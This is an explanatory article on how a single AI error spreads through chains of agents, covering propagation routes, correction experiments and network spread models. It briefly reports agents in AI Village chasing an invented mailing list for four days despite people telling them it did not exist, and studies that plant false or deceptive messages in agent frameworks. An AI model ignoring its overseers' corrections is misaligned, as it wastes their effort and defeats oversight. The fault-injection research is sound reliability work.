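# How one AI error spreads through chains of automated systems

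## What does it mean for an AI error to cascade?

An AI error cascades when other systems accept it and act on it, spreading its effects beyond the system that made it. Programs and models now process much of what other models produce, often with no person in between. The damage from a mistake depends largely on how those systems handle it.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., Gradient Institute, Australia, 2025) illustrates the process with a manufacturer that runs its supply chain through four AI agents. The forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart in a sales report as "105K units", ten times the true figure. A procurement agent calculates the raw materials needed for 105,000 units and places rush orders at premium prices. A production-planning agent moves workers off other product lines and schedules overtime.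 A logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks and extra warehouse space in three states. By the time managers notice the error, the company has committed millions.

In this fictional company, only the forecasting agent made a mistake. The other three agents acted sensibly on a wrong number. The production planner even had what looked like confirmation of the forecast, because it received word that the materials were on their way, but they were coming only because of that forecast.

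The forecasting agent is *upstream* of the other three because they use its output, and they are *downstream* of it. A *consumer* is any program, model or agent that takes another system's output as its input, and a *handoff* is the point at which the output becomes an input. *Fan-out* is the number of consumers that use one output directly. The forecast has a fan-out of two because it goes directly to procurement and production planning. Logistics seems to get the error indirectly, from the production plan.

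People use the word *agent* loosely, but *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. A program that sends a model one prompt and stores the answer is not an agent in this sense, but it can still be a consumer and pass on an error just as well as an agent can.

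A false claim can also appear in a system's output without having spread in any way that matters. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines *adoption*. An agent adopts a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion or action depends on it. A purchase order for 105,000 units' worth of steel adopts the wrong forecast even if it never mentions the forecast, while a note that quotes the figure and rejects it as implausible does not adopt it. A text search for the false number would find the note and miss the order. Reid and colleagues argue that language-model agents typically adopt what a peer gives them, a claim that experiments with planted errors can test.

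Nothing in the supply-chain example crashes, either. A failure is *silent* when a system keeps running and returns wrong output without an error message. Arize's *What Are Cascading Failures?*, an explainer from a company that sells monitoring tools for agents, gives a smaller example. A lookup tool returns an account balance of 1499 in cents, but the agent reads it as dollars. The eligibility check, the proposed payment and the confirmation to the customer are then consistent with one another but wrong. A test of the lookup tool would find no fault, since the tool correctly returns cents.

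### Messages, shared files and training data

Errors travel from system to system by three main routes, which differ in speed and in how much anyone can undo afterwards.

An error can spread through the messages that systems send each other as they run, as in the supply chain example. Each handoff takes only as long as the next agent needs to respond, and Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can cross a whole system faster than a person can step in. If somebody catches the mistake before any agent has acted outside the system, the fix may be as simple as restarting the task. After that, restarting is not enough, because correcting the forecast does not cancel trucks that are already booked.

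Resetting an agent to its state before an error often fails to fix the problem, even when the agent has not affected any outside system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. According to these annotations, resetting the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. The agents changed nothing in any shared or third-party system in 92 of the 95 runs. A reset would probably rescue a smaller share of runs in which agents place orders or move money.

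An error in a shared file or piece of software reaches every machine or agent that loads it, even if they never exchange messages. A small, real example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a group chat and work mostly unattended. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* recounts how OpenAI's o3 referred to a 93-person mailing list that did not exist and told another agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. According to Reid and colleagues, every agent that came across the file then treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days trying to recover the list, while people in the chat repeatedly told them there was nothing to recover.

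Errors that spread by the same route can do very expensive damage very quickly when the shared object is software that acts by itself. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Sculley, Holt and colleagues cite the case in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* as a warning about leaving such code in place. The case involved no AI error, and the code was the firm's own, but it shows how quickly faulty software can do harm. When one faulty file reaches machines across a whole network, as in the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, it can affect many organisations at once.

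A shared file is easier to clean up in one respect, because someone can replace the original with the last good version. As a similar precaution, Sculley and colleagues recommend that a consumer keep a frozen copy of an upstream signal until somebody has vetted the new one, though this sometimes means working with stale data. But replacing the original does not correct the copies consumers have already made or undo what they have done. AI Village notes that its agents tend to take a peer's statements at face value and write them into their own memories, so deleting the empty file might not have ended the search. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists shared memory and searchable document collections alongside messages as channels for false beliefs, because agents store unverified claims there and later use them as premises.

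Training data carries an error from one model into a later one. This is normally the slowest route, since nothing happens until someone trains or updates the later model, and it is also the hardest to reverse. Deleting a wrong record from a dataset does not change a model that has already learned from it. The model stores what it learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and there is usually no single parameter to correct. Training on model output over several generations can also cause a general decline that researchers call model collapse.

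Sculley and colleagues describe live models that influence the selection of their own future training data, and pairs of systems that influence each other only through the outside world. Their example of the second kind is two stock-market prediction models at different investment companies, with no direct connection between them. A bug in one changes how it bids, which may change how the other buys. Such loops are harder to detect when they develop gradually, as they do when the owners update their models infrequently, so slowness gives less protection than one might expect.

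### Compounding errors are a different problem

The most familiar argument for distrusting long chains of AI steps is that small chances of failure accumulate, which is different from one error cascading. If a task has ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In general, n independent steps of reliability p all succeed with probability pⁿ.

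*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges the formula to calculate how long a task a model can manage. If each step succeeds with probability p, the success rate falls to s after H = ln s / ln p steps. At 95% reliability per step, the chance of success falls to 50% after about 13 steps; at 99%, it takes about 69. The formula implies that a modest gain in reliability per step lets a model manage a much longer task, though people usually quote it as bad news about long tasks.

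This assumes that every step is equally reliable, that steps fail independently and that no step repairs an earlier one. Independence is a poor assumption. In the reasoning traces from *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), the error rate was 8.9% on steps that followed an error and 3.1% on steps that followed a correct step. When errors cluster like this, more runs finish without any error than if the same number of errors were scattered at random.

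Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, found that a model can complete chains of tasks far more often than its success rate on single tasks predicts. They gave models linked tasks that required calls to other software. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when it did them separately, which predicts a pass rate (pⁿ) of about 35% on chains of 20. It passed 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, because on a chain the grader checks only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones depend on. Nobody has measured how large that part is, but pⁿ looks like a useful baseline and a poor forecast.

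A more serious problem with pⁿ is that it counts many separate chances to go wrong, whereas in a cascade one thing goes wrong and later steps accept it. The manufacturer would lose just as much money even if the procurement, planning and logistics agents were perfectly reliable, in the sense that each always did the right thing with the input it got. After the initial error, the outcome depends on whether any later step rejects it.

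A toy calculation makes the contrast plain. Let an error enter at step one of ten, and give each of the nine later steps a 10% chance of catching it. The error survives to the end with probability 0.9⁹, about 39%. If no step ever questions its input, it survives with certainty. So where errors compound, an extra step is one more chance to fail, while in a cascade it is also one more chance to stop the error, provided the step checks anything. (The calculation treats the nine chances as independent, which is generous: models with the same blind spot will tend to miss the same error.)

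Actual failures involve both errors that spread and separate, unrelated errors. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault that led to the failure occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run in the larger of their two collections. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept and reused the wrong information, and in 34 a second, causally unrelated fault contributed. These results suggest that a single error often spreads a long way, but the method also favours that finding. Wang and colleagues instructed the annotating model to look for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure, and their sample contained no runs in which an early fault had done no harm.

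### Overload spreads traffic, not false content

Computer networks had cascading failures long before language models, and the shared name causes some confusion. In the older kind, a service slows down and requests to it begin to queue. The queued requests time out, the programs that sent them try again, and the retries add traffic until healthy services slow down too. Load can spread this way without any machine holding a false value.

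Agents can set off this kind of failure too. If the software around a tool tries a failed call three times, and the agent also tries the tool three times, one stuck call becomes nine, as Arize points out. Capping the retries and lengthening the wait between them fixes this. These measures don't help with the misread chart, and extra capacity would only deliver the wrong number sooner. The servers are idle in that case, and the alarms for traffic and response time don't go off.

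However, one kind can turn into the other. Arize describes a tool that times out because a service is overloaded and returns its error message as ordinary text. The model treats that text as information and writes that the account has no transactions. Every later step relies on this false statement, and the session is recorded as a success.

Some security writers use the term for all of this. SC Media reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, describes cascading failure as an initial defect amplified until it affects the whole system. In that description, malicious actions as well as errors "fan out" across connected agents. The definition is reasonable for a list of risks, but it is too broad for deciding where to put a check, because a limit on traffic and a test of whether a figure is plausible catch different problems.

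### Undeclared consumers

Once the forecasting team discovers the misread chart, it can warn only the users of the figure it knows about. Sculley and colleagues, engineers at Google, explained in 2015 why a team often doesn't know everyone who uses its model's predictions. When the team makes predictions widely available, or writes them to files and logs, other systems begin to use them without the team's knowledge. They call these systems *undeclared consumers*. Undeclared consumers appear because engineers use the most convenient signal, especially close to a deadline. They are hard to find afterwards unless the upstream team has restricted access or required formal agreements from the start. Compilers and similar tools can list the dependencies between pieces of code, but comparable tools for data were far less common at the time.

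The same paper states a related principle, *Changing Anything Changes Everything*. Training a machine-learning model sets the weight of each input in light of the others. If the typical values of one input shift, the right weights for all the rest may shift too, so nobody can change one part in isolation. The principle also covers settings, thresholds and the choice of data. Undeclared consumers extend the effect beyond the team, because a change to one model alters the inputs of another that the first model's owners didn't know existed.

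Correcting one error can cause another downstream. Suppose an upstream signal has always read too high, and a downstream model has learned to compensate. If the upstream team corrects the signal without announcing it, the downstream model keeps compensating and its output is now wrong. The upstream team, meanwhile, has good reason to think it has made things better.

Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience and gave no count of how often any of this happens. Most of the consumers they described were also systems that an engineer had to connect to the data source. A language-model agent hardly needs an engineer for this, because it can use any document or log it has permission to open. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few organisations deliberately build systems of connected agents. The main exception was coding tools that hand subtasks to worker agents.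 But agents that work for different employees may still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. The manufacturer's arrangement of four agents in a known order was therefore unusual. It was also fortunate in one respect, because anyone who found the error could have traced it from agent to agent. A team that finds its own mistake in a shared document may have no list of whom to tell.

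## Do downstream agents correct an upstream error or build on it?

Downstream agents do both, and the experiments disagree about which is more common. An error *attenuates* if its effect shrinks as it passes downstream and *amplifies* if its effect grows. Most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what the later agent could see and what it had to do. An agent that has to review an answer and can read the original question often corrects the error, while one that has to build on a plausible claim corrects it much less reliably.

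### Many wrong plans still end in right answers

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, had three language models answer multiple-choice questions in sequence. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviewed their work and gave the final answer. Barrak ran eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions from three benchmarks: AGIEval (exam questions), LogiQA (logic) and PythonIO (programming). The share of wrong plans varied a great deal:

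| Planner | AGIEval | LogiQA | PythonIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.49% | 28.62% | 11.02% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.43% | 22.03% | 3.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.35% | 15.19% | 0.79% |

Barrak concludes that the vast majority of unrecoverable failures began with a flawed plan. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because Barrak blames the planner whenever all three agents are wrong, so a question that was too hard for every model counts as a planning error that spread.

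Barrak's accuracy figures imply that later agents repaired most of GPT-4o's wrong plans on AGIEval. Of GPT-4o's 526 plans, 213 were wrong, but the pipelines it started gave only about 84 wrong final answers. The later agents must therefore have repaired at least 129 of the wrong plans, or 61%. The results depended on which models filled the other two roles. About 60 of those wrong answers came when GPT-4o filled them, and about 24 when Claude and Gemini did.

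Other combinations corrected far less. On LogiQA, pipelines with GPT-4o as the planner produced 162 wrong plans and about 136 wrong final answers. On AGIEval, pipelines with Gemini as the planner produced 58 wrong plans and about 57 wrong final answers, so the two later agents barely reduced the number of errors.

Barrak also measured how often each model repaired a wrong answer from the stage before and how often it spoiled a right one. Claude did best as an executor, repairing 10.01% and spoiling 0.25%. GPT-4o repaired the most as a critic (5.20%, against 0.89% spoiled), while Claude spoiled the most in that role (1.90%). Gemini repaired only 1.27% as an executor, and Barrak calls it a weak corrector. That seems unfair, because the rates are shares of all answers, including those that needed no repair, and Gemini never worked as an executor directly after GPT-4o, the planner that left the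 most errors to fix.

*Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026) tested two small models, Phi-3-14B and Gemma-2-9B, on 266 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, machine learning and networking. Each model answered the questions, read the other's reasoning alongside its own, and answered again. Phi-3 corrected 37 of its 45 wrong answers and changed 6 of its 221 right answers to wrong ones. Gemma-2 corrected 14 of its 21 wrong answers and changed 10 of its 245 right answers to wrong ones. On the networking questions, Gemma-2 corrected five answers and changed six from right to wrong.

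A little algebra shows why the better model gained less. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong before revision, r the share of those that the revising agent repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. The error rate after revision is

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)h

which is lower than e only if e is greater than h / (r + h). With Gemma-2's figures the break-even point is about 5.8%, and its initial error rate was 7.9%. A revising step with these values of r and h would help a model that is wrong 20% of the time and harm one that is wrong 3% of the time. In practice r probably falls as well, since the mistakes a strong model still makes tend to be on hard questions. This may be why so little changed after Gemini's plans.

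### Revising a text can also remove what was right

Most of what agents send each other is prose, where a claim can become vaguer or disappear, as well as being right or wrong like a multiple-choice answer. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) followed individual claims through 500 chains of agents, half with two agents and half with three. The agents wrote about ten subjects, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and everything earlier agents had written.

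The researchers split each response into single claims and gave each claim a hallucination score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less factual support. They calculated the score by comparing claims with reference facts and asking a language model to judge them. The average score attenuated along the chains, falling from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the third in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains. But factual accuracy, a separate measure of agreement with the reference facts, fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769.

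How agents handled individual claims partly explains this. In 35.2% of the transitions between agents, the next agent corrected a false claim, and in 19.4% it weakened one. It kept the error in 21.3% and made it worse in 7.3%. In another 11.4% it dropped the claim, which lowers the hallucination score without correcting anything, and in 3.8% it damaged or needlessly removed a correct claim.

However, the reported averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first and Llama-3-70B always wrote third, so part of the headline fall in the score reflects the difference between those two models. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders of their three models in a separate test. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, the final scores were 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it wrote first. Some of the attenuation therefore looks real, perhaps a little over half. The loss of accuracy may depend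 more on which model wrote last, because chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.789 and 0.791 on accuracy.

A single model that could consult retrieved documents had an accuracy of about 0.8, higher than the three-agent chain, but its hallucination score was also higher.

### Reports of an error can look like new errors

Studies that use a language model to count errors in agents' messages can mistake a correction for an error. Suppose a booking agent has the wrong destination for a trip, and the planner catches the error, writing that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task says Barcelona. A model told to flag every statement that contradicts the facts will probably flag the planner's message too, because it contains the wrong city.

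In an earlier study by Rodrigues, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor wrote travel plans together, and the booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination and airport. When every agent received the others' full outputs, the hallucination rate measured by a contradiction judge rose from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues took this to mean that the booking agent's error had spread to its teammates. Rodrigues (2026) withdrew that claim in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, after finding that the judge had distorted the results by counting agents' reports of a teammate's error as hallucinations.

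For the new analysis, three judges from different companies labelled six facts in each of 1,832 saved outputs. They separated values an agent asserted as its own from values it attributed to someone else. When only asserted values were counted, sharing outputs changed the rate by −0.021 (95% confidence interval −0.046 to +0.004) instead of +0.265. The planner or advisor, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, produced 50 outputs after being exposed to the wrong destination. In 49 of them it only reported that destination as another source's claim, and in the other it gave the correct city.

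A simple calculation nearly reproduces the size of the false effect. The planner and advisor wrote five of every eight outputs that the judge scored, and the destination and airport were two of the six facts. If both agents always mentioned the two wrong values without treating them as true, the rate would rise by 5/8 × 2/6, or 0.208, close to the 0.204 they actually contributed.

This doesn't show that agents never adopt a teammate's error. Only ten trials used full sharing, and no person has yet checked the judges' labels. With Llama-3.3-70B agents, 2 of 40 exposed outputs asserted the wrong destination. Rodrigues then ran 40 new trials per condition in November 2026, using two Claude models as judges. Sharing lowered the rate of wrong assertions by 0.051 if both judges had to agree, but raised it by 0.016 if either was enough. The original prompts had asked agents to flag discrepancies,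 which could have made them unusually careful, but the agents still reported conflicts after Rodrigues removed those requests.

The result with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, is more encouraging. In 16 trials per condition, sharing cut the rate of wrong assertions from 0.156 to 0.018 according to one judge and from 0.212 to 0.047 according to another. On the first judge's figures, the booking agent, which introduced the error, must usually have stopped asserting the destination in its own instructions because its teammates objected.

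### Planted errors and obedient models

Rodrigues planted the wrong destination, and planting errors is a common method in this field. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous for researchers to wait for them in a live system. Planting faults also lets researchers compare the same task with and without the error.

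In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 types of fault in three existing agent systems. MetaGPT passes work along a line of agents that write software. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, using agents to criticise and refine the answers. Camel pairs two agents, which in this test shopped on a simulated website. Each system ran once on GPT-5 and once on DeepSeek-V3. The researchers measured robustness by taking the tasks a system could solve without a fault and calculating the share it still solved with one.

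Plausible falsehoods did much more damage than badly formatted tool calls. When a separate language model rewrote messages in MetaGPT to include false facts, remove expressions of doubt or add invented reasoning, MetaGPT still solved 45.34% of the tasks it had solved before with GPT-5, and only 23.29% with DeepSeek-V3. When a tool call was badly formatted, the tool returned an error message, the agent tried again, and MetaGPT and Table-Critic still solved more than 90% of the tasks they had solved before.

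GPT-5 sometimes did worse than DeepSeek-V3. In Table-Critic, a judging agent decides whether an answer needs correction. Jia and colleagues instructed this agent to trust the answers unconditionally and then planted errors in the reasoning behind them. Table-Critic kept 70.61% of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 and 6.32% with GPT-5. The GPT-5 judge followed the instruction and let the errors through, while the DeepSeek-V3 judge often challenged them anyway.

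GPT-5 failed because it followed its instructions, and DeepSeek-V3 succeeded largely by disobeying them. The practical danger is therefore a prompt that tells a capable agent to treat an upstream result as settled. GPT-5's failure does not show that stronger models are worse at catching errors. When the instructions left an agent free to notice a problem, GPT-5 did better, both with false facts and with impossible plans (55.90% against 43.84%). Similarly, *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (2025) reports that code-writing systems lost less accuracy in robustness tests when they ran on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5.

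### What explains the different results

Whether an error was natural or planted explains less than one might expect about whether later agents correct it. Phi-3 repaired 37 of 45 natural errors, while MetaGPT failed more than half the time when falsehoods were planted. One would expect natural errors to be harder to fix, since they cluster on questions that later agents also find difficult, whereas researchers usually plant errors in tasks that the system can do. The distinction matters more for interpreting the figures. If a system fails a task after a fault is planted, its earlier success on that task is good evidence that the fault was responsible. Barrak had no such comparison, so nobody can tell how many of the final errors would have occurred even with a perfect plan.

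Planted faults may also differ from those that occur in practice. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises a study of about 1,600 runs across seven agent frameworks. The most common failures were repeated steps (15.7%), actions that didn't match the agent's reasoning (13.2%) and not recognising when to stop (12.4%). We can learn little about any of these from experiments that plant false facts.

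Plausibility is the better-supported explanation, because the gap between malformed tool calls and false facts appeared within the same system. The tool returns an error message when a call is malformed, but a false fact gets through unless an agent already has the correct information or checks the claim.

The agent's job matters too, but it is hard to say how much. Jia and colleagues emphasise that Table-Critic, which loops through criticism and revision, kept more than 89% of its successes after they planted an unworkable plan, while MetaGPT's line of agents kept as little as 43.84%. The systems were doing different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the loop's effect. Barrak held the questions and models constant. Three copies of GPT-4o scored 57.41% on AGIEval when each received the current answer and returned a new one, and 77.19% with defined roles and a structured handoff, but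 the two setups differed in several ways at once. Rodrigues's travel agents caught the wrong city even though their main job was to write a plan, not review one.

Developers have also replaced most of these models, including every model that Barrak, Sakib and Das, Jamshidi and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues tested, and the Haiku and Llama models in the travel study. Opus 5.5 is the main exception, and its results come from one travel task. Newer models probably notice more errors, but they also make fewer, so a revising agent has fewer errors to fix and could still change just as many right answers to wrong ones.

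Access to the source seems to be the most important difference. In all the studies where errors mostly shrank or failed to spread, the later agents had some independent way to know the right answer. Barrak's executor and critic could read the question, Sakib and Das's models had already answered the question themselves, and Jamshidi and colleagues' agents were writing about textbook subjects. The travel planner had the correct destination in its own instructions. Much of what these studies call correction is a second attempt at the same task.

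A second attempt helps only if the second agent can succeed where the first failed. Every agent in Barrak's LogiQA pipelines could read the question, but three copies of GPT-4o together scored only 71.38%, compared with 67.49% for GPT-4o alone.

Even a very capable agent may be unable to correct an error if it can't see the source. Jia and colleagues come closest to testing this with a fault that deletes essential information from a message. MetaGPT, whose agents can look back through a shared record of messages, kept more than 90% of its successes, while Camel, which has no such record, kept about 67%, though again on a different task. The procurement agent in the manufacturer example is worse off than either, because it receives a forecast of 105,000 units and never sees the chart. It could still compare the figure with past orders, but only if it has them and somebody has made that part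 of its job.

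## How does the shape of a network decide how far an error spreads?

Suppose every system in a network passes its output to three consumers, and each consumer adopts an error with probability 0.3. One wrong output then leads to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 further wrong outputs on average, and those lead to 0.81 more. The average total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten systems, including the one that made the mistake. If the adoption probability is 0.4, each wrong output leads to 1.2 more on average, and the sum grows without limit. After ten steps, the error has reached an average of about 32 systems, compared with about 7 when the probability is 0.3.

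The tipping point comes when each wrong output leads to an average of one more. With three consumers, that means an adoption probability of one third. Near that point, a small difference can decide whether the error keeps growing. A probability of 0.3 is too low with three consumers but high enough with four.

By chance, a single error can spread much less or much further than these averages. Even at 0.4, about 56% of errors die out because the first few consumers happen to reject them, and the high average comes from the other 44%. A team could therefore see several errors die out in a network where the next one spreads to every consumer.

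This arithmetic assumes that an error always moves on to new consumers, each of which has one chance to adopt it. Agents that work together more often form a small group and read each other's messages repeatedly. An agent may receive the same false claim from several other agents, or accept it at first and reject it later.

### A model of repeated contact

The propagation model of Xie and colleagues allows for both. It has two rates. The adoption rate β is the probability that an agent holding the error passes it to a given reader in one round of messages. The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent holding the error drops it by the next round. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the error in round t, then

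s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β s_j(t))]

where the product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first term covers an agent that already held the error and kept it. The second covers an agent that did not hold it, multiplied by the chance that at least one upstream agent passes it on. With β = 0.37, a single upstream agent that certainly holds the error succeeds 37% of the time, two succeed 60% of the time and four 84%. The formula treats four colleagues repeating one mistake as four independent attempts to persuade, even if they all got it from the same place.

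While few agents hold the error, the equation simplifies. The expected number of affected agents then grows by a factor of roughly (1 − δ) + βρ(A) per round, so the error spreads if

βρ(A) > δ

Here A is a table of who reads whom, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, the factor by which the number of possible routes through the network grows, in the long run, with each extra step. In a mesh of five agents that all read one another, a message can go from any agent to four others, so ρ(A) is 4. In a star, four workers communicate only through a central agent. A route can leave the centre in four ways but leave a worker in only one, so the number of routes quadruples every two steps and ρ(A) is 2. The branching example is the special case in which ρ(A) is 3, β is 0.3, and δ is 1 because each system passes on an error once and then plays no further part.

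Xie and colleagues fitted the model to groups of five agents, running 20 trials of five rounds each for every shape. They planted a random codeword and counted an agent as affected if its output contained the codeword. By the end, the codeword had reached every agent in the star, 98.2% of those in the mesh, 92% in a one-way chain and 82.3% in a chain with a few two-way links.

The test measures how far text spreads when agents have no reason to doubt it. Repeating a meaningless codeword is therefore different from adopting an error in a cascade.

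A second experiment used a claim that an agent could act on, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. The researchers planted it in the first or central agent of six existing frameworks, each with three or four agents. The error reached every agent in five of the frameworks and an average of 89.2% of agents in the sixth, a chain built with LangChain, even though the teams included reviewers. The network's shape mainly affected how fast the error spread. In chains it moved one agent at a time, in stars it spread to the workers as soon as the central agent adopted it, and in meshes it reached everyone within three steps. The final figures may differ so little because almost any arrangement of four agents lets an error reach all of them.

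### Starting at the hub or at a worker

Where the error started made a much bigger difference. A *hub* is a system whose output reaches many others, such as the manager in a star. In the two star-shaped frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, an error planted in the manager spread to 100% of the system, while one planted in a worker spread to only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

The model correctly predicts that an error spreads more from the hub than from a worker, but it underestimates the difference. In the simplified equation, an error's early growth depends on how central its starting point is, and the hub in a star of four agents is √3 (about 1.7) times as central as a worker. The measured hub-to-worker ratios were 6.3 and 10.3.

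There are at least two likely reasons for the gap. Workers are instructed to obey the manager, which has no instructions to obey them, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the manager's central position from that of its authority. The worker figures are also suspiciously low. If they are shares of agents, as in the paper's other tests, 9.7% is less than the one agent in four that started with the error. The worker must often have ignored the planted claim or never had a turn, and in those cases the manager had nothing to reject.

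### The growth condition fails for a chain

The one-way chain shows a more basic problem with the condition βρ(A) > δ. In the appendix, Xie and colleagues define this chain as five agents that each read only the agent before them. Its longest route has four handoffs, so the number of longer routes is zero and ρ(A) = 0. Since 0 cannot be greater than δ, the condition predicts no growth at any adoption rate, but the codeword reached 92% of the agents.

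The simplification causes the problem, because the full equation works for the chain. If only the first agent holds the error, and β and δ take their fitted values of 0.92 and 0.005, the equation gives a coverage of about 93% after four updates, the fewest that can carry an error from one end to the other. The condition tests whether an error would keep multiplying forever. An error in a chain can't, because the chain ends, but it can still reach every agent before it stops spreading.

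The researchers started all five agents in the simulated chain at the average coverage observed after the first round, rather than starting with one affected agent. They then chose β and δ to match the four later observations. They call the condition a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

In stars and meshes, the condition has the opposite weakness, because almost any error would meet it. The fitted recovery rate was 0 in the star and 0.025 in the mesh, so the condition would predict that an error shrinks in the mesh only if β were below about 0.6%. Recovery may have been so low partly because, once every agent in a trial had produced the codeword, the researchers counted all of them as affected in the remaining rounds, whatever they wrote next.

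The adoption rate, β, is also less constant than the model requires. Its fitted value was 0.92 in the chain, 0.67 in the star and 0.37 in the mesh. If β described how credulous the agents are, rearranging them should not change it. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) points out that adding links changes the amount of communication unless the modeller holds it fixed, which may explain the differences. If each sender has a fixed budget, more links mean less exposure through each one.

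Taken further, this undermines the idea that the number of links matters. If an agent holding the error causes a fixed number of new adoptions per round, split evenly among its readers, early growth is the same whether it has one reader or four. The fitted values of βρ(A) are roughly consistent with this, at 1.34 in the star and 1.48 in the mesh, but two values are very weak evidence.

In a separate test, the spectral radius failed to predict which network would accumulate the most error. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) defines the table of links so that a chain has a ρ of 1, the lowest of the shapes it compares, which should make the chain the most stable. Over 100 trials, the chain accumulated the largest error, roughly twice as much as the star or the mesh, and the observed ranking was the reverse of the predicted one. The paper attributes this to ρ describing how one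 disturbance grows, whereas most of the error in its task came from small random deviations that each agent added. The result doesn't refute the theory, because this error came from compounding rather than a cascade, but a designer who chose the chain for its low ρ would have got the worst result of the three.

### Instructions spread further than messages

The near-total spread in the six frameworks also depended on how the error got in. Xie and colleagues wrote it into the system-level instructions of the agent where it started. An agent has good reason to follow those instructions, and much less reason to question them than it would a message from another agent.

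When the researchers instead sent a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it seldom reached the final result. They tested this in the six frameworks on data analysis, multi-step mathematics and general knowledge tasks. In most combinations of framework and task, the claim reached the final result in 0 to 11.7% of 60 runs. The exception was MetaGPT, the software assembly line, where it did so in 46.7% of runs on the mathematics problems. This measure differs from the share of agents affected, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between them is too large for the difference in measurement to explain all of it.

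Messages designed to deceive succeeded much more often, but the results differed widely between CrewAI and LangGraph, which are both stars with four agents. Deceptive messages reached the final result in 98.3% to 100% of LangGraph's runs and only 31.7% to 51.7% of CrewAI's. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to how each framework routes and coordinates its messages. An engineer who knows that a system is a star can therefore tell where an error would do the most damage, but has little idea how likely it is to spread. That depends on β, which the paper's verification layer reduces.

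### Adding up the paths

Most workflows end, so it is better to follow an error along every path it can take than to ask whether it would grow endlessly. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

Suppose that each handoff at the manufacturer whose forecasting agent misread a chart passes on 0.6 of whatever error arrives. The production planner gets 0.6 of the forecasting error directly and another 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 through the procurement agent, for a total of 0.96. The logistics agent reads only the production plan, so it gets 0.6 × 0.96, or about 0.58. Each handoff reduced the error, but the planner still received nearly the full amount because the error arrived by two paths.

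REPA replaces the invented 0.6 with measurements. The researchers run a workflow twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model, the observer, compares what each agent received and produced in the two runs. It scores the differences from 0 to 1 on four scales: factual error, hallucination, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task. From many such pairs the researchers estimate how each agent's input combines the errors sent to it, and how its output responds to that input. The prediction for the final answer is then

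ŷ = C(I + W + W² + … + W^L)MBz

In this formula, z is the error measured at its source, and B describes where it enters. M is each agent's response to its own input, and W carries an error from one agent's output to the next agent's output. Each power of W collects the paths with that many handoffs, L is the length of the longest path, and C picks out the final answer. The sum stays finite even when agents give each other feedback, because REPA treats every call to an agent as a new point in the workflow. Two agents that exchange three rounds of messages become one longer path. The sum therefore doesn't have to meet a spectral condition, and the formula works for a chain.

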